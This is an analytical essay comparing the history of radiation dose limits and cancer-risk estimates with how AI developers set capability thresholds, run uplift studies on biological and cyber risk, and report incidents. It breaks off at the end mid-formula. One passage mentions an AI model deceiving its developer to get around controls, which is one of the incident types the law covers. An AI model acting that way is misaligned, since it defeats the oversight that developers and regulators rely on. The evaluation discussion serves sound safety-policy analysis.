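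Klos and Rentetzi date the adoption of the linear no-threshold model to 1956 for the National Academy and 1959 for the ICRP. The ICRP set out its reasons more fully in recommendations published in 1966. It saw no practical alternative to assuming that risk rises in proportion to dose and that all doses add up. A companion report put the risk of leukaemia at about 20 cases per million people per rad. For someone who received the full 5 rad a year for 40 years, the calculation is:

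- 5 rad × 40 years = 200 rad
- 200 rad × 20 cases per million per rad = 4,000 cases per million people

That is one person in 250. At half the dose it is one in 500, and at a hundredth of the dose one in 25,000. The calculation gives zero cases only at zero dose, so a committee that uses it cannot find a safe dose and has to decide how many cases are too many.

The estimate depended heavily on which diseases the ICRP counted. Its 1990 figure of 4% per sievert for all fatal cancers gives 80,000 deaths per million at the same 200 rad (2 sieverts), 20 times as many. Most of the difference comes from solid tumours, most of which had not yet appeared in 1966. A mistake about the shape of the line at low doses would have had to be very large to matter as much as this omission.

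### Was the straight line justified?

Critics object that the committees adopted the model on weak evidence. The evidence that mutations in flies rose in proportion to dose came mostly from high doses. In one of the few long experiments at a low dose rate, Ernst Caspari and Stern gave flies about 2.5 r a day for three weeks and found no significant increase in mutations. Edward Calabrese, a toxicologist and one of the model's best-known opponents, argues that Muller knew of this result before he gave his Nobel lecture. Stern's group repeated the experiment and concluded in 1949 that the evidence as a whole still fitted a straight line, but Calabrese disputes that conclusion.

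The objection is stronger for cancer. Lewis had data on few people at low doses, and the dial painters' bone cancers rose much more steeply with dose than a straight line allows, which showed that the same dose-response curve does not fit every tumour. Klos and Rentetzi also cite the historian Angela Creager, who argues that the model gained its authority from institutions and politics but does not say that it is wrong.

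Defenders reply that the ICRP chose a rule for protecting people and did not claim it was a law of nature. In 1966 the commission acknowledged that its assumptions might be wrong, but thought them unlikely to underestimate the risk. If the risk curve starts almost flat and steepens later, as it did for radium and bone cancer, a straight line drawn from high doses down to zero overstates the harm from small ones, and a committee that uses it will protect workers more than they need. But if small doses did more harm per rad than large ones, the line would understate the risk.

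I would say the critics are right about the evidence of the time and the defenders are right about the decision.

The committees could not measure the risk at low doses or wait decades before setting a limit. Assuming that risk rises in a straight line with dose also lets an employer add up doses from different years and sources without knowing their order. But extra protection has drawbacks, such as money spent on shielding that saves nobody or a frightened patient refusing a useful X-ray. People still dispute how well the straight-line model describes very small doses.

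### Treating an AI threshold as crossed

AI developers also have a precautionary rule. If tests cannot rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, the developer applies the safeguards as though it had. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that in 2025 the company's policy required the stricter standard if a model had reached a threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below one.

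Anthropic first used the rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). ASL-3 is meant to prevent people with basic technical training from using a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to prevent theft of the model's weights. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided after its previous model to apply these protections to the next one even if it had not yet shown that they were needed. It wanted the safeguards working before they were required.

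The most informative evidence came from an uplift study, in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic had judged beforehand that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, and every participant's plan contained critical failures, but Anthropic decided that the result was too close to the limit to rule the danger out.

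That was a reasonable decision, because the groups were so small. Each average had a range of plus or minus 13 percentage points. If this is the spread between participants, a rough 95% range for the uplift is about 1.7 to 3.6, which includes 2.8. The same calculation for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, which had an uplift of 1.70, gives an upper end of about 2.5, so the trial could rule out 2.8 for that model. But if the 13 points are the margin of error on the average, the upper ends are about 4.4 and 3.0, and the trial could not rule out 2.8 for either model. To halve the margin, Anthropic would have needed about four times as many people, for the same reason that Lorenz would have needed thousands of mice.

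The other tests gave mixed results. On two long virology tasks, a score below 50% ruled out the danger, a score above 80% counted as reaching the threshold, and a score in between called for further evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. On a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat experts on 17, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern. Outside specialists found that it substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process but made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 64% on the virology tasks, and Anthropic released it under the ordinary protections after weighing the other results. "Cannot rule out" was thus a judgement based on all the evidence.

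Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the model was close enough to being risky that the company could not rule it out, though the company did not claim to know that it was.

In July 2025 OpenAI made a similar decision when it treated ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and uses software tools, as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI defined High as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. OpenAI reasoned that earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that several improvements that each looked minor could together make a model cross it. The 1958 dose formula also rests on the idea that small amounts matter because they accumulate.

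The evidence OpenAI cited was modest. On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the model did better than its predecessors but worse than the median expert, who scored 42%. It correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions from the biosecurity group SecureBio that required searching the literature, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven experts who tried it for three to five hours each thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but they found mistakes that could set such people back by months. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) lists safeguards the decision triggered, including refusals and systems that send suspicious requests to experts for review. NTI, which works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the company in *Risky Business* for acting without definitive evidence.

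### How developers have used the rule since

The precaution soon became routine. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card repeats the wording about definitive evidence almost exactly. OpenAI also followed the rule with Astra in August 2026, before confirming that the model was Critical for cyberattack. This gave OpenAI time for measurement, and the further evidence showed that the caution had been justified.

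Anthropic's first use of the rule has not led to as clear an answer. In May 2025 it called the ASL-3 protections provisional and said it might remove them if Opus 4 turned out not to need them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still says only that the company has "conservatively treated" its recent models as able to help people with basic training make known weapons. Mythos 5.1 exceeded 80% on both virology tasks, so the case for the safeguards is stronger than it was. But Anthropic writes that once the matching safeguards are in place, it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold. This saves effort, but the company may never learn where the threshold lies, which it would need to know to judge how much protection a more capable model requires.

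Anthropic handled its next biological threshold differently. A model reaches this threshold if it can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. The company concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had not reached it, because the model had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would notice. One exercise gave evidence against this conclusion. Five biologists worked with AI specialists on a plan to protect crops from an engineered fungus, and the graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from those of general microbiologists. Anthropic did not treat the threshold as crossed, but it restricted access to advanced biology.

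*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably falls short of the threshold, but objects that this conclusion depends too heavily on the opinions of a few experts, perhaps fewer than ten, only three of them on chemical weapons. It also criticises Anthropic for not asking outsiders to check the biological and chemical assessment before release. With so few experts, the case for a firm "no" is not obviously stronger than it was for Opus 4 in 2025, when Anthropic chose caution. The extra restrictions narrow the practical difference, but outsiders cannot tell from the two decisions how much doubt leads Anthropic to treat a threshold as crossed.

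Precaution also has drawbacks for ordinary users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how a filter sends biology requests that look risky to a less capable model. Such filters also catch harmless questions, so a biologist working on a vaccine may get worse help.

The rule is a good default while the safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent. But a developer using it can estimate less than the ICRP could with the linear model. The ICRP had counted leukaemia cases at high doses, so it could estimate how many a given dose would cause and compare one limit with another. A developer that cannot rule out a threshold has no estimate of how likely an attack is, or of how far the safeguards reduce that chance. It could still state in advance how large a trial it will run and what upper limit on the uplift would rule the danger out. Anthropic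 named such a figure for Opus 4, 2.8 times, but applied it to the average result instead of the top of the range. The average came in just below that figure, and Anthropic had to rely on judgement.

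## Long-term follow-up and the lowering of limits

By 1966 the ICRP had assumed that cancer risk rises linearly with dose, but researchers could find out how steeply only by following exposed people for decades. As deaths among those people accumulated, the ICRP's estimate of the risk from a given dose rose about tenfold between 1966 and 1990.

### Leukaemia among radiologists

Doctors had suspected a link between X-rays and leukaemia since at least 1911, when a report described four cases in people with long exposure. In 1931 Aubertin wrote that he had seen myeloid leukaemia in five radiologists and in only one other physician over the same period. But as Doll recounts, two reviewers who listed the known radiation injuries in 1934 could not decide whether to include leukaemia. Case reports alone could not settle the question because nobody had worked out how many cases to expect.

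In 1944, a researcher named March compared causes of death among radiologists and other physicians. He looked up members of the American Roentgen Ray Society in published death notices and found 173 with a known cause of death. Leukaemia accounted for 4.57% of these deaths, or about eight people. It accounted for 0.44% of more than 50,000 deaths among other physicians, so he would have expected fewer than one among the 173. March had only shares of deaths, not death rates, and leukaemia's share also rises if people die less often of other causes. But for this to explain a tenfold difference, radiologists would have had to avoid about nine tenths of all other deaths.

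Edward Lewis, the fruit-fly geneticist who had argued for the straight line in 1957, examined the death certificates of 425 radiologists who died between 1948 and 1961. In *Leukemia, Multiple Myeloma, and Aplastic Anemia in American Radiologists* (1963), he reported a clear excess of all three diseases but no deaths from chronic lymphatic leukaemia. If the excess of leukaemia had arisen only because doctors were quicker to diagnose it in their colleagues, that type should have appeared as well. Schubauer-Berigan and Wenzl (2001) put the leukaemia death rate of radiologists who worked before 1940 at about three times that of other physicians.

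Other cancers took much longer to show. *Mortality of British radiologists* groups 2,698 men by when they took up radiology, in periods that roughly match the different exposure limits. Researchers traced all but 27 of the men, and 228 had died of cancer by 1997. According to *100 years of observation on British radiologists* (2001), those who registered after 1920 had almost the same overall cancer death rate as other doctors. But the rate was 41% higher among those registered for more than 40 years (95% confidence interval 3% to 90%). A study that stopped after 20 or 30 years could have missed this excess.

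The radiologists who started after 1954 had no detectable excess. They probably received much lower doses, but hardly any of them had been followed for 40 years by 1997, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks.

Long follow-up can also mislead if the comparison is wrong. In 1956 Warren compared average ages at death and reported that American radiologists lost 5.2 years of life compared with physicians who had no contact with radiation. But radiology was a new speciality with many young members, so the average age of those who died would have been low even if radiologists had been no more likely than other physicians to die at any given age.

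### Alice Stewart and X-rays in pregnancy

In 1956 Alice Stewart, a British epidemiologist, published evidence of harm from a dose far smaller than a radiologist received in a career. Leukaemia and other cancers had killed 1,416 children in Britain between 1952 and 1955. Her team studied about a third of these cases and asked the children's mothers, along with mothers of healthy children, whether they were X-rayed while pregnant. The mothers of the children who died reported abdominal X-rays nearly twice as often.

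The main scientific objection was that a mother whose child has died may search her memory harder than one whose child is well. Klos and Rentetzi describe how Brian MacMahon avoided this problem in 1962 by using medical records instead of interviews to find out which mothers had been X-rayed. He studied 734,243 children born in the north-eastern United States and confirmed the link. In 1970 Seymour Jablon and Hiroo Kato reopened the argument when they reported no increase in childhood cancer among bomb survivors exposed in the womb.

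In his 1995 lecture, Doll concluded that the objections to the view that X-rays in pregnancy caused childhood cancer were probably invalid. The risk rose with the number of films taken late in pregnancy, and it fell over the years as doses fell. He thought the study of bomb survivors had given a different result by chance, since it covered only 1,263 children. Two of them developed cancer before the age of 15, when fewer than one would have been expected. Doll's position in 1995 therefore differs from the one described by Klos and Rentetzi, who cite the historian Gayle Greene in writing that he worked to discredit Stewart, and who place him among those who saw no measurable harm from very low doses.

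The estimate he accepted was an extra 6% risk of childhood cancer per gray, or 6 extra cases in 10,000 at a dose of 10 milligrays. A doctor who X-rayed a thousand pregnant women would therefore cause less than one extra cancer on average, and the child would fall ill years later, under another doctor's care. Edling's 270 examinations in Sweden could hardly have revealed such a risk. But Lambert cites an estimate that X-rays in pregnancy caused about 5% of childhood cancers, or some 75 cases a year in Britain and 300 in the United States.

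### The atomic bomb survivors

The most important radiation study, which followed survivors of the atomic bombs, nearly closed after a few years. The Atomic Bomb Casualty Commission, an American body working with Japan's National Institute of Health, began by giving survivors regular medical examinations, which soon showed more leukaemia and cataracts among the heavily exposed. But by 1954 the commission was trying to examine some 5,000 people and a matched comparison group, most results were negative, and participants were dropping out.

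Fallout from a hydrogen bomb test that year made the effects of small doses an urgent question for governments. In 1955 a committee under Thomas Francis recommended recording deaths in a much larger group instead of examining a small one. This became the Life Span Study. Researchers first chose about 100,000 people from a group nearly three times as large that was living in Hiroshima or Nagasaki at the census of 1 October 1950, and later expanded the study to 120,000. They recorded each person's cause of death, and afterwards also registered cancers that people survived.

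The study suited the purpose well because it included both sexes and all ages, doses ranged from almost nothing to nearly lethal, and everyone had received the dose at a known moment. But it began five years after the bombs, too late to record the first leukaemias, and a dose delivered in seconds may not have the same effect as the same dose spread over a career.

*The importance of data from the atomic bomb survivors* describes how leukaemia dominated the early results and how other cancers emerged. The first Life Span Study report, in 1962, found excess deaths from leukaemia but no clear effect on other causes of death. Local cancer registries had already recorded an increase in solid tumours in 1957 and 1958, and by 1965 the death records showed one too, though the relative increase was smaller than for leukaemia.

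### Why the 1966 estimate was too low

The ICRP had set up a task group in 1964 to put numbers on these risks. Its report guessed that all other fatal cancers together would come to about as many cases as leukaemia. Converted to modern units, the estimates developed as follows:

| Year of the ICRP estimate | Leukaemia, per Sv | Other fatal cancers, per Sv | Total, per Sv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 0.2% | about 0.2% | 0.4% |
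| 1977 | 0.2% | 1.05% | 1.25% |
| 1990 (workers) | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4% |

The leukaemia figure only doubled, while the figure for other cancers rose 18-fold. This is mainly because, twenty years after the bombs, most of the leukaemias caused by radiation had appeared but most of the solid tumours had not. The guess that radiation would cause as many leukaemias as other cancers roughly fitted the deaths to date, but those deaths were not representative of later ones.

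Age made this worse, because radiation seems to multiply a person's ordinary risk of solid cancer, which is much lower at 30 than at 70. If radiation adds 30% to the rate at every age, most of the extra cancers come in the last third of life. Survivors who had been children in 1945 were still young adults in 1966. In 1990 the ICRP gave much more weight to this multiplying pattern when it projected future deaths.

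The dose estimates also changed. Researchers had estimated each survivor's dose from distance and shielding, using a system completed in 1965 that relied partly on weapons tests in the Nevada desert. Its estimates for Hiroshima included a large dose of neutrons, which do more damage than gamma rays. Physicists revised the system in 1986 and cut the Hiroshima neutron estimate to roughly a tenth, partly because humid air absorbs neutrons better than desert air does. The number of cancers stayed the same, so gamma rays had to be responsible for more of them. *Japanese Legacy Cohorts* dates the first use of the new doses in risk analysis to 1989, a year before the ICRP's new recommendations.

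### The limit of 20 mSv a year

A worker who received the old limit of 50 mSv every year from age 18 to 65 would accumulate 2.35 Sv. The new estimate changed what that meant:

- 50 mSv a year at the 1977 estimate: 2.35 Sv × 1.25% ≈ 2.9% chance of a fatal cancer
- 50 mSv a year at the 1990 estimate: 2.35 Sv × 4% ≈ 9.4%
- 20 mSv a year at the 1990 estimate: 0.94 Sv × 4% ≈ 3.8%

The ICRP cut the limit to an average of 20 mSv a year, which did not quite offset the rise in the estimated risk. Someone exposed at the new limit for a whole career would face a slightly higher risk than the ICRP had thought it was allowing in 1977. Few workers come near the limit. World Nuclear News' *New approach to very low radiation doses needed, says nuclear industry* (2026) gives the average for nuclear power station workers as 0.18 mSv a year, which over 47 years adds a risk of about one in 3,000.

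The United States kept its annual limit for workers at 50 mSv (5 rem). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was already rewriting its rules when the ICRP published its lower limit, and it declined to adopt that limit for workers because of its own regulatory experience, according to *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework*. In 2012 the commissioners rejected a staff proposal to prepare a reduction, and in 2016 they dropped the wider revision. The 50 mSv limit, which dates from 1958, therefore still applies.

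The limit for the lens of the eye took longer to fall. The ICRP had assumed that exposure spread over years caused cataracts only if the total dose reached several grays, and it allowed 150 mSv a year. Later studies found cataracts at lower doses. In 2011 the ICRP put the threshold at about 0.5 gray and cut the limit to an average of 20 mSv a year, the same as for the whole body. Some research suggests that cataracts may have no threshold.

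The NRC has kept its limit of 150 mSv a year and points out that this is less than half the new threshold of 0.5 gray. This is a poor comparison because the threshold applies to the total dose. A worker exposed at the limit would reach it in three years and four months.

### What nuclear workers add

Nuclear workers have individually measured radiation doses, which the early radiologists lacked, so researchers can compare workers with higher doses against colleagues with lower ones. Comparing workers with the general population could hide a small effect of radiation, because people in work are healthier. Among British nuclear workers, for example, the overall cancer death rate was below the national rate.

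Long-term studies usually report the excess relative risk, the fraction by which a dose raises the ordinary rate. *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure* analysed the British national registry and found an excess relative risk for solid cancer deaths of 0.24 per sievert, so a dose of one sievert would raise the death rate from these cancers by 24%. INWORKS, a study of French, British and American workers, had found 0.33, and the figure for comparable male atomic bomb survivors was 0.29.

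The agreement is encouraging, but some of it is expected because INWORKS includes most of the British workers. In 1990 the ICRP halved the risk derived from the bomb survivors to allow for slow exposure, but the worker studies show no sign that slow exposure halves the risk. Still, the 90% range for the British workers runs from 0.01 to 0.48, so the true figure could easily be half that for the survivors. A longer INWORKS follow-up of nearly 310,000 workers, published in 2023, found an excess of 0.52 per gray, and the estimate was no lower among workers who received less than 100 milligrays in total.

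### The dispute over the linear model in 2025 and 2026

Below about 100 mSv, any increase in cancer deaths would be so small that no study is likely to confirm it or rule it out by counting deaths. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers. At the ICRP's figure of 5% per sievert for the general population, 100 mSv raises the risk of death by half a percentage point. A study would need about 100,000 exposed people and as many unexposed people to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. For 10 mSv, it would need about 10 million in each group.

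In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the linear model and the rule that exposures be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). This rule requires employers to reduce doses below the limit when they reasonably can. The American Institute of Physics quotes the order's claim that the model and the rule "lack sound scientific basis". According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Energy Department dropped ALARA in January 2026 without a direct replacement.

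The NRC published its own proposal in July. It would replace ALARA in the regulations with a requirement that employers take specified measures as a worker's dose passes specified levels. It would keep the linear model, because the agency found no alternative ready to use. The order had also told the agency to consider limits based on a safe dose. The NRC declined, citing an analysis that if there is a threshold dose for cancer, it is no higher than 1 rem, well below the 5 rem limit.

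The agency complains that under ALARA, companies don't know when to stop reducing doses. They spend very different sums to avoid the same dose, and many spend far more than the agency's own guideline of $5,200 per person-rem. At a risk of 4% per sievert, that guideline values preventing one fatal cancer at $13 million. This is a fair criticism of how people apply the rule, but the agency estimates the savings to industry that it could quantify at only about $9.5 million a year.

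NRC chairman Ho Nieh told reporters that the exposure standards "are not changing" (McDermott 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). The basic limits would stay the same, but the NRC's proposal would let companies apply for higher limits for members of the public, case by case, and let workers exceed some annual limits if they stay within a multi-year total.

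The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* defends the linear model as scientifically established and holds that no level of exposure is safe. This position is stronger than the evidence at the lowest doses supports. Scientific American's *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* raises the concern that people living near nuclear sites could receive more radiation than they do now.

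The American limit itself gives the defenders a better argument. By the arithmetic above, a career at 50 mSv a year carries a 9.4% risk of fatal cancer, and the NRC accepts the model behind that figure. American workers have been much safer than this because their employers kept doses far below the limit, as ALARA required. The NRC expects good practice to continue without the rule, and companies may keep their present programmes. Any rise in doses would show in the workers' dose records, but the same proposal would reduce some of the duties to report them.

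The nuclear industry's position is more moderate than the President's. World Nuclear News reports that in November 2026 the World Nuclear Association accepted the linear model as the best current basis for protection. The association asked regulators to set a practical cut-off below which they would require no further effort, and argued that present rules force companies to treat recyclable material as radioactive waste. An employer can use such a cut-off without believing that the risk below it is zero.

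### The records that made revision possible

MacMahon could check Stewart's result because hospitals had recorded which women they X-rayed before anyone knew which children would fall ill. The nuclear worker studies also depend on records made before the outcomes were known. Workers wore badges that measured their exposure, employers added up the readings, and registries later matched the totals with death certificates.

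Because the Life Span Study recorded every cause of death, researchers did not have to guess in advance which disease to look for. In the 1950s scientists worried most about mutations and leukaemia, but researchers could also use the study to detect the cancers of the lung, breast and stomach that came later. Medical examinations were useful for conditions that do not kill, such as cataracts, but researchers learned less about cancer from following 5,000 people closely than from recording the deaths of 100,000.

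Somebody also had to review the evidence regularly. A United Nations committee has done so since 1958, and the ICRP issued general recommendations in 1977, 1990 and 2007. These reviews did not guarantee a change in the limits, as the American limit shows, and Lambert finds that limits often lagged behind clear evidence of harm. But they required the committees to look at new figures even without a scandal.

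### Incident reporting for AI

AI law has begun to create records of harm. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act's voluntary code of practice gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

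California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a deadline of 72 hours.

How a law defines a reportable incident matters more than its reporting deadline. California's definition includes the theft of model weights and the loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. It also includes catastrophic harm and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 injured nobody, so it would count, if at all, only under the clause on deception. The European code is broader here because it includes cyberattacks. A law that counts incidents only after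 someone is injured will record visible harms, like the burned hands of early radiation workers.

Like Codman's burn reports, these reports don't include a count of the cases where nothing went wrong. The laws could require developers to regularly report their total number of agent runs, broken down by model, tools and safeguards.

Harm that surfaces late is the harder problem. Suppose the police find a laboratory where someone has tried to make a pathogen, and want to know whether a model helped a year earlier. A developer that has deleted its logs cannot answer. Under the European code, developers are to keep their incident documentation for at least five years, but this does not cover a conversation nobody recognised as an incident at the time. Keeping every conversation would seriously intrude on privacy, but a developer could keep a smaller record for longer, such as which requests its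 biology filters flagged, and let an outside body search it under strict rules.

### How developers revise their thresholds

Developers already revise their policies often. Anthropic has changed its own about every four months since 2023.

AI companies have both tightened and loosened their safety policies. In October 2024 Anthropic raised the maximum gap between full assessments from three months to six. In March 2025 it made its policy stricter by adding a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. Two months later, shortly before first applying its ASL-3 protections, it narrowed the security standard, which no longer required protection against employees with sophisticated access to its systems. Its 2026 change to its pause commitment loosened the policy further. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks, and five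 months later Google added harmful manipulation to its list.

Loosening a limit is not always wrong, even though radiation limits mostly went down over a similar history. A developer that learns a safeguard is useless should drop it. When the ICRP revised its limits in 1990, it could point to the deaths and corrected doses behind the change, and a critic could redo the calculation. OpenAI and Google had no comparable evidence when they made opposite decisions on manipulation, because nobody had followed up the people whom models might have manipulated. SB 53 helps a little by requiring large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to their framework.

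Outsiders also need to know how far a threshold has moved. Anyone can compare the radiation limits of 1934 and 1990 by converting roentgens to millisieverts, but there is no such conversion between two descriptions of an AI model's ability. When a developer rewords a threshold, it could reassess a few of its earlier models under both versions and publish which ones would have changed category.

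## What tests of AI models can show about dangerous capability

In 1928, physicists gave radiation protection a common unit, the roentgen. A committee could then write a limit that meant nearly the same thing in Erlangen and New York, apart from the dispute over where to hold the meter. Meters also had to agree with one another, so national laboratories built standard instruments. In 1931, Lauriston Taylor of the American Bureau of Standards carried a portable one to Europe, where it agreed closely with the British and German standards. A hospital could then send its meter to the national laboratory for checking.

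AI developers describe dangerous abilities in words and look for them with several kinds of test, whose results share no scale. Some of these tests still give good evidence, particularly about the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

### Thresholds at three companies

The table compares thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's thresholds come from version 3.4 of its policy, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the High level for each. Google's wording dates from September 2025. Google updated its framework in April 2026, and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes a version that still covers all three areas.

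| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI, High level | Google, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential | Meaningfully helps novices to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
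| AI research | Could replace all research staff at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles | Equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | AI progress speeds up substantially, or the model could do all the work of a research team at a similar cost |

No entry contains a test score, so each company has to decide which results would count as crossing.

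OpenAI's wording for biology describes an experiment in which one group of novices works with the tools of 2021 and another with the model. The model would reach the High level if its help enabled novices to make a known threat. Nobody will let volunteers make a dangerous pathogen, so developers use substitutes such as written plans, exam questions or laboratory work with harmless material. They then have to decide how large a difference between the groups on these substitutes is "meaningful". Google's wording is even harder to test, because expected harm also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how many would die, and a developer cannot learn either number by testing a model.

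Anthropic's other biological threshold, for new kinds of weapon, is more specific. It covers a model that could help a well-funded team develop a weapon as damaging as COVID-19 by letting the team do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and like OpenAI's 2021 baseline, it stays fixed while competitors' models improve.

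Testers can have a model carry out a real cyberattack in a closed environment. If the model finds an unknown flaw in a real browser and writes a working exploit, the test demonstrates the capability directly. Astra did this in OpenAI's tests, which helps to explain how the company could move within a month from not ruling out the Critical level to confirming it. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level. Testers still have to judge whether a target was "reasonably hardened". Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattack, so even an alarming result would not count as crossing one.

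The thresholds for AI research contain the most numbers. Anthropic's example of doubling the rate of progress starts with a year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so the gain has to be 9 × 9 = 81, not 18. Anthropic must also compare the new pace with the fastest it sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

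Anthropic has declared this threshold met, but not because of a test result. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's prospectus, filed on 10 November, which bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress. The day before that filing, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling it only expects.

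Acting on a forecast is sensible here because benchmark results come months after the research behind them, and Anthropic had admitted a week earlier that it had previously recognised such an acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders cannot check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

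The measurements alone were too close to the threshold, a twofold speed-up in progress, to settle whether Anthropic had crossed it. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures, although most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's later assessment found roughly a doubling, with a range from about 1.3 to 3, which is too wide to show whether the speed-up was above or below 2.

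### Question sets, automated tasks and expert testing

Most testing starts with questions that have known answers, or tasks that a program can check. These tests are cheap to run, and a developer can use the same set on every model to see which does best. It is much harder to tell how far ahead the best model is. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) contrasts AI scores with temperature, where every degree is the same size. Benchmark scores don't have equal steps, so going from 80% to 90% may take a trivial or an enormous improvement, depending on which questions remain.

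*General capability* therefore treats scores as ordinal: they rank models but don't measure the distance between them. Anthropic's cut-offs of 50% and 80% on its virology tasks are reasonable, but nobody knows how much more dangerous a model that scores 80% is than one that scores 50%.

In red-teaming, experts probe a model freely and can follow up surprising answers, which a fixed set of questions does not allow. One working exploit proves that the model can produce one, but two weeks without one proves little, because someone with better prompts might have succeeded. In biology even success is hard to recognise, because the experts read a plan and give an opinion on whether it would work. The verdict may then depend on which experts were consulted, particularly when a company consults as few as Anthropic did for Mythos 5.1.

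### What uplift studies have found

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes the most ambitious kind of uplift study, in which novices carry out the central steps of a simulated attack, with or without a model.

Two biology studies published in 2026 gave very different answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and elsewhere, compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. Both groups worked through eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biological weapons, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who used only the internet on three of the four task sets for which expert scores were available. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the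 novices were not getting all the help available.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomised trial by the research group Active Site, in which 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from genetic material. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 who had only the internet. People with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling all five, the researchers estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, but the range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have made no difference.

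Because so few of the 153 participants finished, the main result is weaker than that number suggests. A standard approximation puts the ratio between the two groups between about 0.2 and 2.8. Active Site could not quite have ruled out an uplift of 2.8, the most that Anthropic had considered acceptable for Opus 4, even with a summer of laboratory work.

The most likely reason the studies' results differ is that a model can give a novice the right answer but not the manual skill to carry it out. Someone who contaminates a cell culture fails even with good advice. The computer study is therefore a poor guide to how many people could make a weapon. The laboratory trial is dated because it ended in August 2025, and today's models are far more capable than the ones its participants used.

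In early 2025, METR ran an uplift study on programming that is relevant to the thresholds for AI research. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a range from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

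The models in that study are also out of date, but the developers' mistake still matters. OpenAI's threshold compares a model with a good human assistant, and a company might apply it by asking its researchers how much the model helps them. The sixteen developers would have given a confidently wrong answer. METR later found the experiment hard to repeat, because many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The missing tasks were probably ones where AI helped most.

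### From a test score to a chance of harm

Suppose a developer had measured the uplift perfectly. It would still need several other numbers to estimate the danger. For a biological attack, a simple model is:

expected attacks a year = *N* × *L* × *R*

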